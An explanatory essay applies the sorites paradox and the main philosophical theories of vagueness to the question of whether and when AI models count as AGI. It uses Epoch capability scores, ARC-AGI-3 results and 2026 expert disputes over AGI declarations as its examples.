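# The Sorites Paradox and Vague Thresholds for AGI and AI Capability

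## The paradox of the heap and its AI version

The sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, is an argument that starts with an obvious truth about a vague word and reaches an obvious falsehood through steps that each look harmless. A word is vague when it has no evident sharp boundary and has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Heap", "bald", "tall" and "old" are the standard examples. A more recent one is "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks but has no agreed definition. Because AI models improve in small steps, the paradox bears on whether AGI has arrived, and on any safety policy or law that takes effect at some level of AI ability.

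The original argument starts with one grain of wheat, which does not make a heap. Two grains do not make a heap either, because a single grain seems too little to make the difference. If two do not, three do not. After 999,999 such steps, it follows that a million grains do not make a heap even when piled together, which is false. The paradox of the bald man has the same form. A man with one hair is bald, and adding one hair never makes a bald man not bald, so every man is bald, however thick his hair.

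Knowing more facts does not settle whether a vague word applies in a borderline case. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, points out that most basketball players are clearly tall and most jockeys clearly are not, but that we can know the height of someone in between very precisely and still not know whether to call them tall. Vague words are everywhere, and Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, looks to the languages of logic and mathematics to find precise ones.

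Historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides of Miletus, a Megarian philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). "Sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. Nobody knows why Eubulides devised it. Later Greek philosophers used it in debate, most notably the Sceptics, who used it to attack the Stoics' claims to knowledge. It works well in debate because the attacker asks only for concessions that seem too small to refuse. Interest then lapsed until the late nineteenth century, when some Marxists, including Plekhanov, took the paradox as proof that ordinary logic fails. The founders of modern logic mostly considered vague language outside the scope of logic. The large philosophical literature on vagueness dates from the last fifty or sixty years.

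People also reason this way outside philosophy. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of someone who puts off an unwelcome task because tomorrow would always do just as well, and a dieter who thinks one more chocolate never matters.

### A row of 101 models

An argument of this kind needs a sorites series: a row of cases, each barely different from the next, that runs from where a word clearly fails to apply to where it clearly applies, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions:

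1. The cases lie in order along some dimension that decides whether the word applies, such as height for "tall".
2. Neighbours in the row differ only very slightly, or not noticeably at all.
3. The word (or its negation, as with "not a heap") is true of the first case and false of the last.

The second condition gives the argument its force. People seem to use vague words as if a very small difference never changes whether the word applies. Philosophers call this apparent rule tolerance, following Crispin Wright's work in the 1970s. If "tall" is tolerant, anyone a millimetre shorter than a tall person is also tall.

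A series for AGI can be built from 101 AI models and one fixed test, marked from 0 to 100. Each model is numbered by its score, from model 0 to model 100. Suppose that everyone means the same thing by "AGI", that only the score on this test matters to whether a model is AGI, and that everyone knows every score exactly. Model 0 answers nothing correctly and is clearly not AGI, while model 100 does everything anyone could ask of an AGI and clearly is one. The tolerance premise is that if a model is not AGI, neither is the model one point above it.

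### Three forms of the argument

The step-by-step form lists each premise separately. Model 0 is not AGI. If model 0 is not AGI, model 1 is not AGI. If model 1 is not AGI, model 2 is not AGI. The list continues to the hundredth conditional, which links model 99 to model 100, and the conclusion is that model 100 is not AGI. Reaching it requires only one logical rule, applied a hundred times: *modus ponens*, which allows one to infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q".

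A second form replaces the hundred conditionals with one general premise and proceeds by mathematical induction, the method by which mathematicians prove that something holds of every whole number. Write N(n) for "the model that scores n is not AGI", with n limited to the scores on the test:

- N(0)
- For every n below 100, if N(n), then N(n+1)
- Therefore, for every n, N(n)

The line-drawing form instead starts from what everybody accepts, that model 0 is not AGI and model 100 is. Since the scores are whole numbers, there must be a lowest score, k+1, at which a model is AGI. That score cannot be 0, because model 0 is not AGI, so there is a model one point below it, model k. Model k is not AGI, because k+1 is the lowest score of any model that is. So for some k, N(k) is true and N(k+1) is false, which means that a single point separates the last model that is not AGI from the first that is.

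In standard logic, the conclusion that there is a line is the negation of the tolerance premise. The principle that there must be a lowest number is equivalent to the principle of induction, so the same mathematics proves that there is no line if we assume tolerance, and that there is one if we assume the two ends of the row. Someone who understands the word "AGI" seems both required to draw a line and forbidden from drawing one.

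Most philosophers think that some step in the argument fails, partly because people use vague words all day without reaching absurd conclusions, but they disagree about which step it is. Dinis stresses that a good diagnosis has to work for every form of the argument. For instance, someone who decides that induction is unsafe with vague words still has to deal with the version made of a hundred plain conditionals, which doesn't use induction.

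The argument also runs backwards. A million grains make a heap, so if removing one grain never destroys a heap, a single grain is a heap. Similarly, if model 100 is AGI and a drop of one point never stops a model from being AGI, then model 0 is AGI, although it cannot answer any questions. Anyone who accepts the premise of the upward argument must also accept the premise of the downward one, because "if model 41 is not AGI, then model 42 is not" is logically equivalent to "if model 42 is AGI, then model 41 is". A critic of AI may say that the newest model cannot be AGI because it is only slightly better than the last one, which was not. An enthusiast can use the same premise to reply that the newest model is AGI, so the last one must have been too. Neither argument works until one of them has shown on other grounds whether one of the models is AGI.

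The philosophers Terence Horgan and Scott Soames discuss a less formal version, the "forced march", in which a speaker walks along the row and has to say whether each model is AGI. She says no to model 0 and no to model 1. If she is right about model 1, she seems bound to say the same of model 2, and if she never changes her answer, she will end by denying that model 100 is AGI. If she changes it at, say, model 58, she has treated two models differently because of a single point, and she will struggle to explain why that point mattered and the one before it did not. Falling silent or saying "unclear" does not solve the problem, because she has to start doing that at some particular model too. Rejecting a premise may be enough to defeat the other forms of the paradox, but someone who rejects it still has to decide what to say about each model in the forced march.

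### Real scores

The closest real example of such a row is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds it by combining the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of general capability. According to the website Globaia, the scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places other models relative to them. To make a score concrete, one has to convert it back into the results that a model with that score would probably get on particular benchmarks.

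Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the summer of 2026. At that rate, one point takes about 26 days. If someone had asked about once a month whether AGI had arrived, the best model would have improved by only about one point, on average, since they last asked. By the principle of tolerance, they should have given the same answer as the month before.

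Progress was less even than the average suggests. Epoch's table lists thirteen record-holders, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The largest step between them was six points, from o1-mini to o1, and the smallest was 0.3, from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. Most were between one and just over three. Scores moved more in the autumn of 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 166, level with Fable 5.1, while Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is eight points above Fable 5.1's October score and about six above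 Epoch's trend line extended to mid-November.

A jump of eight points doesn't break the paradox, because a sorites series only has to be possible, and in this case much of it exists. Sorting the models in Epoch AI's September table by score instead of date fills the gaps between record-holders with lesser releases. From about 139 to about 159, neighbouring models are always less than one point apart. The jump does make tolerance less tempting, since eight points is more than a grain. It may also carry the best model past all the borderline cases, so that nobody has to judge a borderline case on the day that model comes out.

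The index differs from the imaginary test in two other ways. Nobody has identified a score on it at which a model would clearly be AGI, so it lacks the clear case at the far end of the imaginary row. Its scores are also estimates. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Fable 5.1 has 164 in Lee's figures and 166 in the October newsletter, probably because Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. Globaia notes that refitting can shift older scores by a few points. This uncertainty differs from vagueness because more testing would reduce it. In the row of 101 models, everyone already knows every score, and the paradox remains.

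### Vagueness, ambiguity and many-sidedness

People who disagree about whether AGI exists often confuse three problems with the word: vagueness; ambiguity, where a word has several meanings; and many-sidedness, where a word depends on several abilities that do not improve together.

A word can be ambiguous without being vague. "Billion" once meant a million million in Britain and a thousand million in America, and both meanings are exact. The philosopher Kit Fine, quoted by Dinis, says that a vague word has a deficient meaning, while an ambiguous one lacks a single meaning. "AGI" is also ambiguous. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, notes that the term has many potential definitions and uses it there to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Someone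 who thinks an AGI must also be able to run a kitchen could agree with Mollick about everything Fable 5.2 can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. They could resolve that disagreement by saying what they mean by the term, but Mollick's definition would still be vague, because it doesn't specify who counts as an expert or how close to an expert's work is "as good as".

A concept can have many dimensions without being vague. A decathlon tests ten abilities, and an athlete may be superb at one and poor at another, but scoring tables turn the ten results into a total, so the winner is clear. AI has no agreed scoring table, and its capabilities are jagged, with some far above the human level and others far below it. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.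 Which model was nearer to AGI depends on how much weight mathematics gets relative to software engineering. A model can also do well on benchmarks but fall short at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

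Jaggedness is a serious obstacle to deciding whether a model is AGI, but it also makes the sorites harder to set up. The argument needs cases in a single order, and two models with different strengths may have no order until somebody decides how to weigh those strengths. An index supplies the weights, so one can again ask where in the order AGI begins.

The example of the 101 models shows why only vagueness produces the paradox itself. Everyone in the example means the same thing by "AGI", and there is only one score, so the term is neither ambiguous nor many-sided, yet the paradox still arises. Suppose "AGI" were instead defined as a score of 73 or more. Model 72 would not be AGI and model 73 would be, so the tolerance premise would be false at that step. There would then be no paradox, even if the test combined forty unrelated abilities and many people still used the word to mean something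 else.

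## Three answers: a hidden line, many lines, degrees of truth

Most philosophers reject the tolerance premise, but rejecting it does not explain much. Delia Graff, later Delia Graff Fara, compares the sorites with an easier puzzle about a woman called Kate, who takes care of exactly those people who don't take care of themselves. If Kate takes care of herself, then she doesn't, and if she doesn't, then she does. So no such person can exist, and nobody is left puzzled, because the argument identifies the case in which the assumption fails. The sorites shows only that tolerance fails somewhere. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, therefore expects a solution to say why we can't find the false step, why the premise attracts us, how a word can have borderline cases if tolerance is false, and whether some weaker form of tolerance survives.

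### Epistemicism: a hidden line

Epistemicists say that one of the hundred steps is false. They think that somewhere in the row, a model that is not AGI sits next to one that is, and that nobody can know where. The view goes back at least to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus in the third century BC, and its best-known modern defenders are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen. Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) argues that in the original paradox, there is a grain whose removal turns the heap into a non-heap.

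People accept this surprising claim mainly because it doesn't require changing logic. Every statement is still true or false, and every ordinary rule of inference still works. *Vagueness: Two Myths* (Watson, 2026) calls epistemicism the most conservative way to deny tolerance.

Everyone knows every score in the imaginary row, but Williamson holds that they are still ignorant of the exact meaning of "AGI". Slightly different habits of speech would have given the word a slightly different meaning, and no speaker would have noticed. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson adds that knowledge requires safety from error, so a true belief that could easily have been false is not knowledge.

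Suppose the line is at 53, so that model 53 is the lowest-scoring AGI, and that small differences in how people use "AGI" could easily have moved it by up to three points either way. Someone who says "model 55 is AGI" is right, but only by luck. If people had been a little more demanding, the line would have been at 56, and she would still have said it and been wrong. People can know that model 56 is AGI and that model 49 is not, because both are true wherever the line falls between 50 and 56. They cannot know which side of the line models 50 to 55 fall on. This is an example of a margin-for-error principle, on which we can know that a word applies to something only if it also applies to everything within a certain distance.

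The principle also helps to explain why tolerance is attractive. If anyone knows that a model is not AGI, then the model one point above it is not AGI either. This holds throughout the row without producing the paradox. If someone knows that model 49 is not AGI, then model 50 is not AGI. But to reach model 51 in the same way, someone would have to know independently that model 50 is not AGI, which nobody can know.

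The main objection to epistemicism is that nothing people do with the word seems able to fix a line at 53 instead of 52. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, lists the behaviour that epistemicists must attribute to ignorance: speakers hesitate when they have all the relevant information, disagree in ways they can't resolve, or agree that any clear verdict would be improper. A natural explanation is that there is nothing more to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that epistemicism seems to multiply mysteries, since it holds that the patterns of use, the boundaries they fix and the way they fix them are all unknowable.

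Williamson replies that meaning depends on use in the sense that meaning can't differ unless use differs too. This does not imply that anyone can calculate meaning from use, and rival theories don't provide a way to do so either. The reply seems fair, though limited. A supervaluationist, for instance, can't derive the range of acceptable cut-offs from a record of everything people have said about AI.

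The objection is harder to answer if speakers are exactly as reluctant to call model 52 AGI as to call it not AGI. Their use then favours neither verdict, yet one of the two has to be true. Williamson answers that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, because a statement is false whenever it fails to be true, so in a tie "model 52 is AGI" is false. Philosophers still dispute this answer, which appears to give too much weight to which word people happened to start with. If they had started with a word for everything short of AGI, say "narrow", and had been equally hesitant about applying it, the same rule would make "model 52 is narrow" false, and model 52 would be AGI.

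Watson tries to keep bivalence without any sharp line. He thinks people's intuitions support only a loose generalisation, such as "a speed slightly different from a fast one is still fast", which allows exceptions as "dogs bark" does. He also suggests that the cases a vague word applies to may be scattered irregularly through the borderline region. In the row of models, 51 and 54 might be AGI while 52 and 53 are not. This removes the single line but has considerable drawbacks. A model could be AGI while a better one was not, and since the scores are whole numbers, some neighbours would still differ in status, probably at several places instead of one.

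### Supervaluationism: many lines

Supervaluationists think there is no hidden line because nobody drew one. On their view, people have decided enough about "AGI" to settle the clear cases and have left the rest open. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, compares a vague sentence to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin about how to complete it. Each acceptable way of making the sentence precise is a sharpening. A vague statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, which supervaluationists call "super-truth". It is false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise it is neither true nor false.

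Suppose the acceptable sharpenings of "AGI" are the 21 whole-number cut-offs from 40 to 60. Model 70 is AGI on all of them, so "model 70 is AGI" is true. Model 30 is AGI on none, so "model 30 is AGI" is false. Model 50 is AGI on the eleven sharpenings from 40 to 50 but not on the ten from 51 to 60, so "model 50 is AGI" is neither true nor false.

Some statements about borderline cases are still true. "Model 50 is AGI or it is not" holds on every sharpening. "Model 45 is AGI and model 55 is not" fails on every sharpening, because no acceptable cut-off puts the weaker model above the line and the stronger one below it. Fine calls such logical links between borderline statements "penumbral connections". His example is a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, while "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite, although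 each sentence joins two indefinite statements. A theory that calculates the truth value of an "and" sentence only from the values of its two parts has to give both sentences the same value.

Of the paradox's hundred steps, 79 are true on every sharpening. Each of the other 21, from the step between models 39 and 40 to the step between models 59 and 60, is true on 20 sharpenings and fails on one. No step fails on every sharpening, so none is false, which is why nobody can find a false step. But every sharpening has a cut-off, so the general premise that no single point ever makes the difference fails on all 21 sharpenings and is false.

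It follows that "some single point makes the difference" is true, although there is no particular point of which this is true. Supervaluationists say this is not a sharp boundary, because a sharp boundary would require a particular score that is truly the cut-off. Fine compares this to ambiguity. If John went fishing on a riverbank, "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whichever kind of bank one means, but neither half is true on both readings.

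Many people would accept that model 50 either is AGI or is not, while refusing to say that either half is true. In a row of 101 models, "some single point makes the difference" is a longer "or" statement of the same type: the difference lies at the first step, or the second, and so on up to the hundredth. Someone who accepts the short statement on these terms has little reason to reject the long one. The long one still seems odd, because we normally expect that if some point makes the difference, it makes sense to ask which. Rosanna Keefe, a leading defender of the theory, accepts that such consequences are counterintuitive but argues that the theory still does better overall than its rivals. Fine no longer fully shares that confidence. In 2020 he challenged the possibility of a borderline case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on vagueness discusses his challenge.

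Supervaluationism also keeps every classically valid argument valid in a language without a word for "definitely", but adding that word changes the logic. "Model 50 is AGI" then entails "model 50 is definitely AGI", because the second is true whenever the first is. Yet the conditional "if model 50 is AGI, it is definitely AGI" is not true. With the cut-off at 45, model 50 is AGI but not definitely AGI, since other acceptable cut-offs exclude it. So deriving a conclusion from an assumption no longer always proves that if the assumption holds, so does the conclusion.

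### Borderline cases of borderline cases

The range from 40 to 60 has sharp ends. Model 39 is definitely not AGI, while model 40 is a borderline case, though only a single point separates them. Two sharp lines are no easier to believe in than one. This is the problem of higher-order vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary around the borderline cases.

Fine responds that "acceptable" is vague too. The acceptable cut-offs might run from 40 to 60 or from 38 to 61, so it is indefinite whether model 39 is a borderline case. One then needs a set of acceptable ranges, then a set of such sets, and Fine admits that no level seems a natural place to stop. He sees two ways out. One is to count anything that looks remotely like a borderline case as a clear one, which brings back a sharp line further out. The other is to accept that the collection of acceptable sharpenings is irreducibly vague. Neither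 seems satisfactory for a theory whose definition of truth depends on that collection. Mark Sainsbury concludes that vague words have no boundaries at all, and he compares falling under one to being pulled towards a magnetic pole rather than fitting into a pigeonhole.

Epistemicists have less trouble here. Williamson (1997) says in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* that his explanation of our ignorance predicts higher-order vagueness. In the arithmetic above, people can know that models up to 49 are not AGI. To know that they know it, they need a second margin of three points, so they can do this only up to model 46. They can know that models 47 to 49 are not AGI, but they can't know that they know it.

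Philosophers disagree about how many levels of vagueness there are. Williamson argues that a sentence with second-order vagueness must also be vague at every higher level. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* objects that his argument relies on a symmetry: if one sharp meaning could easily have shifted to another, the second could just as easily have shifted to the first. This symmetry may fail because "definitely" is also vague. If it has a stricter meaning under one interpretation of the language than under another, the range of shifts that count as easy may be wider from one side than from the other.

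### Degrees of truth

Both theories so far treat a statement as true or not true. Degree theorists argue that because some people are balder than others, "he is bald" can be truer of one man than of another. Joseph Goguen and Lotfi Zadeh developed this idea in the 1960s and 1970s, using values from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true).

Let "model n is AGI" be true to degree n/100. Its negation takes whatever is left over, so "model 30 is not AGI" is true to degree 0.7. For a conditional, "if A, then B", where A has degree a and B has degree b, a standard rule from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gives

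min(1, 1 − a + b)

The conditional is wholly true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, it loses exactly as much truth as one loses in going from A to B. Take the step from model 41 to model 42. "Model 41 is not AGI" has degree 0.59 and "model 42 is not AGI" has degree 0.58, so the conditional has degree 1 − 0.59 + 0.58 = 0.99. The same is true of every step:

1 − (1 − n/100) + (1 − (n+1)/100) = 0.99

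The argument therefore starts from a completely true premise, that model 0 is not AGI, and uses a hundred conditionals that are each 0.99 true. Each step lowers the degree of truth by 0.01, so the conclusion, that model 100 is not AGI, has degree 0. This explains well why tolerance is appealing, since every instance of it is almost completely true.

Degree theorists differ about what kind of mistake this is. On one definition, an argument is valid if wholly true premises guarantee a wholly true conclusion. The sorites is then valid, but its premises are not all wholly true. Kenton Machina instead requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise, which makes the sorites invalid. It also makes a single use of *modus ponens* invalid, because "model 1 is not AGI" and "if model 1 is not AGI, then model 2 is not AGI" are both true to degree 0.99, but "model 2 is not AGI"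 is true only to degree 0.98.

Critics such as Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, ask where a degree like 0.3 comes from. Halpern adds that "true to degree 0.3" is itself a precise claim, so the theory may only replace one vague statement with a continuum of precise ones. The choice of n/100 was arbitrary. The degree could instead stay at 0 up to model 40, then rise evenly to 1 at model 60. Twenty of the steps would then be 0.95 true and the other eighty wholly true. The way people use "AGI" doesn't seem to favour either set of numbers.

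Nicholas Smith combines degrees of truth with an idea close to supervaluationism. He allows many acceptable assignments of degrees to a vague word and does not require any one of them to be uniquely correct. Decock and Douven (2017) argue that the numerical degrees can come from how our concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space.

The treatment of "and" causes a different problem. On the usual rule, an "and" sentence takes the lower of its two parts' degrees of truth. "Model 50 is AGI" and its negation both have degree 0.5, so "model 50 is AGI and is not AGI" is half true. Kit Fine thought that a contradiction was surely false, even about a borderline case. "Model 45 is AGI and model 55 is not" has degree 0.45, although it counts the weaker model as AGI and not the stronger one.

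Dorothy Edgington avoids these results by giving up the usual rules. Her degrees, which she calls "verities", measure closeness to clear truth and behave like probabilities. A coin has probability 0.5 of landing heads and 0.5 of landing tails, but probability 0 of landing both on the same toss. Likewise, "model 50 is AGI and is not AGI" has verity 0. The steps of the sorites are like tickets in a lottery. For each step, the claim that the change from non-AGI to AGI happens there has verity 0.01, so its denial has verity 0.99. But the hundred small values add up to 1, so the claim that the change happens at none of the steps has verity 0. Edgington's theory therefore shares the supervaluationist oddity, since "the change happens at some step" has verity 1 while no particular step has more than 0.01.

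Edgington also holds that verities are not new truth-values and that her theory and classical semantics describe the same phenomenon without competing. *Verities and truth-values* rejects the second claim, arguing that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two fit together.

Smith keeps the usual rules for "and" and "or" and changes the definition of validity instead. On his account, an argument is valid if the conclusion is at least half true whenever all the premises are more than half true. This definition preserves classical logic. A contradiction can be half true but no more, so it is never true enough to reason from. Those who find even a half-true contradiction absurd will prefer Edgington's version.

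Words that depend on several qualities at once create another difficulty for degrees of truth. If each model has a single degree of AGI-hood, any two models must be comparable, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness without either being redder overall. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with their different strengths, may be another such pair. Smith's many assignments of degrees allow for this. If Astra has the higher degree on some acceptable assignments and Fable 5.1 on others, neither ranking is simply true.

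### Contextualism, and what each theory gives up

Contextualists say we can't find the line because it moves. In Diana Raffman's early version, a speaker on the forced march who switches to "AGI" at model 58 also becomes disposed to call model 57 and several models before it AGI, though she has just denied that they are. She therefore changes her answer without ever treating two neighbours differently in the same context. Graff Fara argues that telling very similar things apart takes effort, so when we compare two neighbours, we treat them as the same for present purposes, and the line falls somewhere else. A common objection is that this describes speakers, while the sorites argument concerns a fixed row of scores. Watson adds that a jury of competent speakers would fail to agree on a cut-off even if the context never changed. Raffman has since moved to a theory on which a vague word has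 many equally permissible stopping places even within one context, and any choice among them is arbitrary.

The table applies each approach to model 50, using the assumptions made above.

| Theory | "Model 50 is AGI" | "Model 50 is AGI or it is not" | What the theory gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism, line at 53 | False, but nobody can know this | True | The idea that speakers who know all the facts about a case can tell whether their own word applies |
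| Supervaluationism, cut-offs from 40 to 60 | Neither true nor false | True | Bivalence, and the expectation that a true "or" or "some" statement has a true instance |
| Degree theory with the usual rules | Half true | Half true | Bivalence, and the complete falsity of contradictions |
| Edgington's verities | Verity 0.5 | Verity 1 | Working out "and" and "or" from the values of their parts |
| Graff Fara's contextualism | Depends on the context | True | A fixed boundary for the word throughout the argument |

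Philosophers weigh these drawbacks differently. Watson regards the loss of bivalence as unacceptable, while Keefe accepts it for the sake of the whole theory. None of the theories would help a committee that had to decide whether model 50 is AGI. Even if epistemicists are right that the question has an answer, the committee could not find it by running more tests.

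## Has AGI arrived? The dispute over a vague word

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but ended by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified but said he thought "we're there", according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The following Monday, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, as Revell notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

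Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said on a podcast that declaring AGI would have no significance, because the term was "very poorly defined" and had become irrelevant marketing. He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. In the same article, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed about the marketing but thought that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

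AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found that none was generally accepted. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's results on newer benchmarks were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

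### One test, two scores

The most disputed result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to work out each game's rules and goal by exploring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second set-up, where it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

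ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, regards the scores as measures of different things. The standard set-up compares all models under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with its maker's own memory features. Astra did remarkably well in both. With the memory features, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games have fixed rules and narrow goals that the real world lacks. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, which counters any charge that it moved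 the goalposts. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, so a low score there is evidence against AGI.

### Arrived years ago, or still missing something

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, they separate how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering language lets a system attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

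This view fits the history of the term, which researchers coined to contrast general systems with narrow ones such as spam filters. Its weakness is that it requires so little skill that a system could attempt everything, do most of it badly, and still count as AGI.

*AGI is Here*, an essay from February 2026, sets a somewhat higher bar. It requires an AI to reason, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. The author thought Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 had just cleared this bar and called them "minimum viable AGI". He admitted that he could perhaps have said the same of Opus 4 or GPT-5, but they were worse on all four criteria and the claim would have been easier to dismiss. Like the speaker on the forced march, he changed his verdict at one point in a series of gradual changes, though he could perhaps have changed it earlier.

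Others think current systems lack something essential. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet first. Walsh expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Gary Marcus answered Huang by citing ten varied tasks that he had set out with Miles Brundage. They think completing at least eight would be strong evidence that an AI is general.

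If a system clearly lacks a necessary ability, it is clearly not AGI, and the problem of small steps doesn't arise. But this objection is only as good as the ability it names. Marcus's list is the most useful because people can check it. A "creative spark" is harder to check. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is awkward for anyone who thinks AI in general lacks a creative spark, but it doesn't refute what Goertzel said about Astra, because a stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra only formalised and verified it. The AGI Society makes the same distinction, warning that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them.

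Bach's complaint is about efficiency rather than ability, and the evidence on efficiency is mixed. Astra learned the ARC games in fewer moves than most people, but it had already trained on vast amounts of text. Its best run cost almost $19,000 for the whole set of games, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Inside the cloud

Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks it is no longer useful to ask whether AGI has arrived. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When AI was far from the cloud, people could point towards it without settling on a definition. Now AI is inside it. The best systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so people can no longer use the term to indicate a direction. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

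A commenter on *AGI is Here* relays a similar analogy from the philosopher Toby Ord. Friends hiking up a mountain walk into cloud, which starts as a little mist and thickens until they can barely see. They may not need to know exactly when they entered the cloud, unless being in it means they should do something, such as rope themselves together.

Toner's cloud consists of many separate definitions, which is mostly ambiguity, while Ord's thickens gradually, which is vagueness. Ord's rope also suggests a practical answer, which is to decide how little visibility makes the rope worthwhile and stop arguing about the word. Ord takes a similar approach in his own forecasts. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median date for "transformative AI", meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. He chose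 this definition because it marks the deadline for making AI safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that even an agreed definition would not help businesses or governments decide what to do, because nothing sudden happens when a system meets it. The builders of the first atomic bomb could see that it had exploded, and its effects were immediate. AI's economic effects, by contrast, depend on products, training, reorganisation and law, which took decades to catch up with electricity and computing. Its dangers depend on how much power people give it as well as on its capability.

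The argument is persuasive about jobs and growth, but less so about risks that could arise before a technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor say they could be wrong in one case, self-improving AI, which might bring sudden changes, but they think definitions of AGI don't track self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

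### Levels and scores

Another response is to replace the yes-or-no question with levels of AGI, as Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. They rated how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI, requires matching at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile or above. They placed the language models of the time at "Emerging".

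These levels give more information than a single label, but they replace one boundary with several. Although the 50th percentile is exact, "skilled" and "most tasks" are vague, so someone could build a sorites series between any two neighbouring levels.

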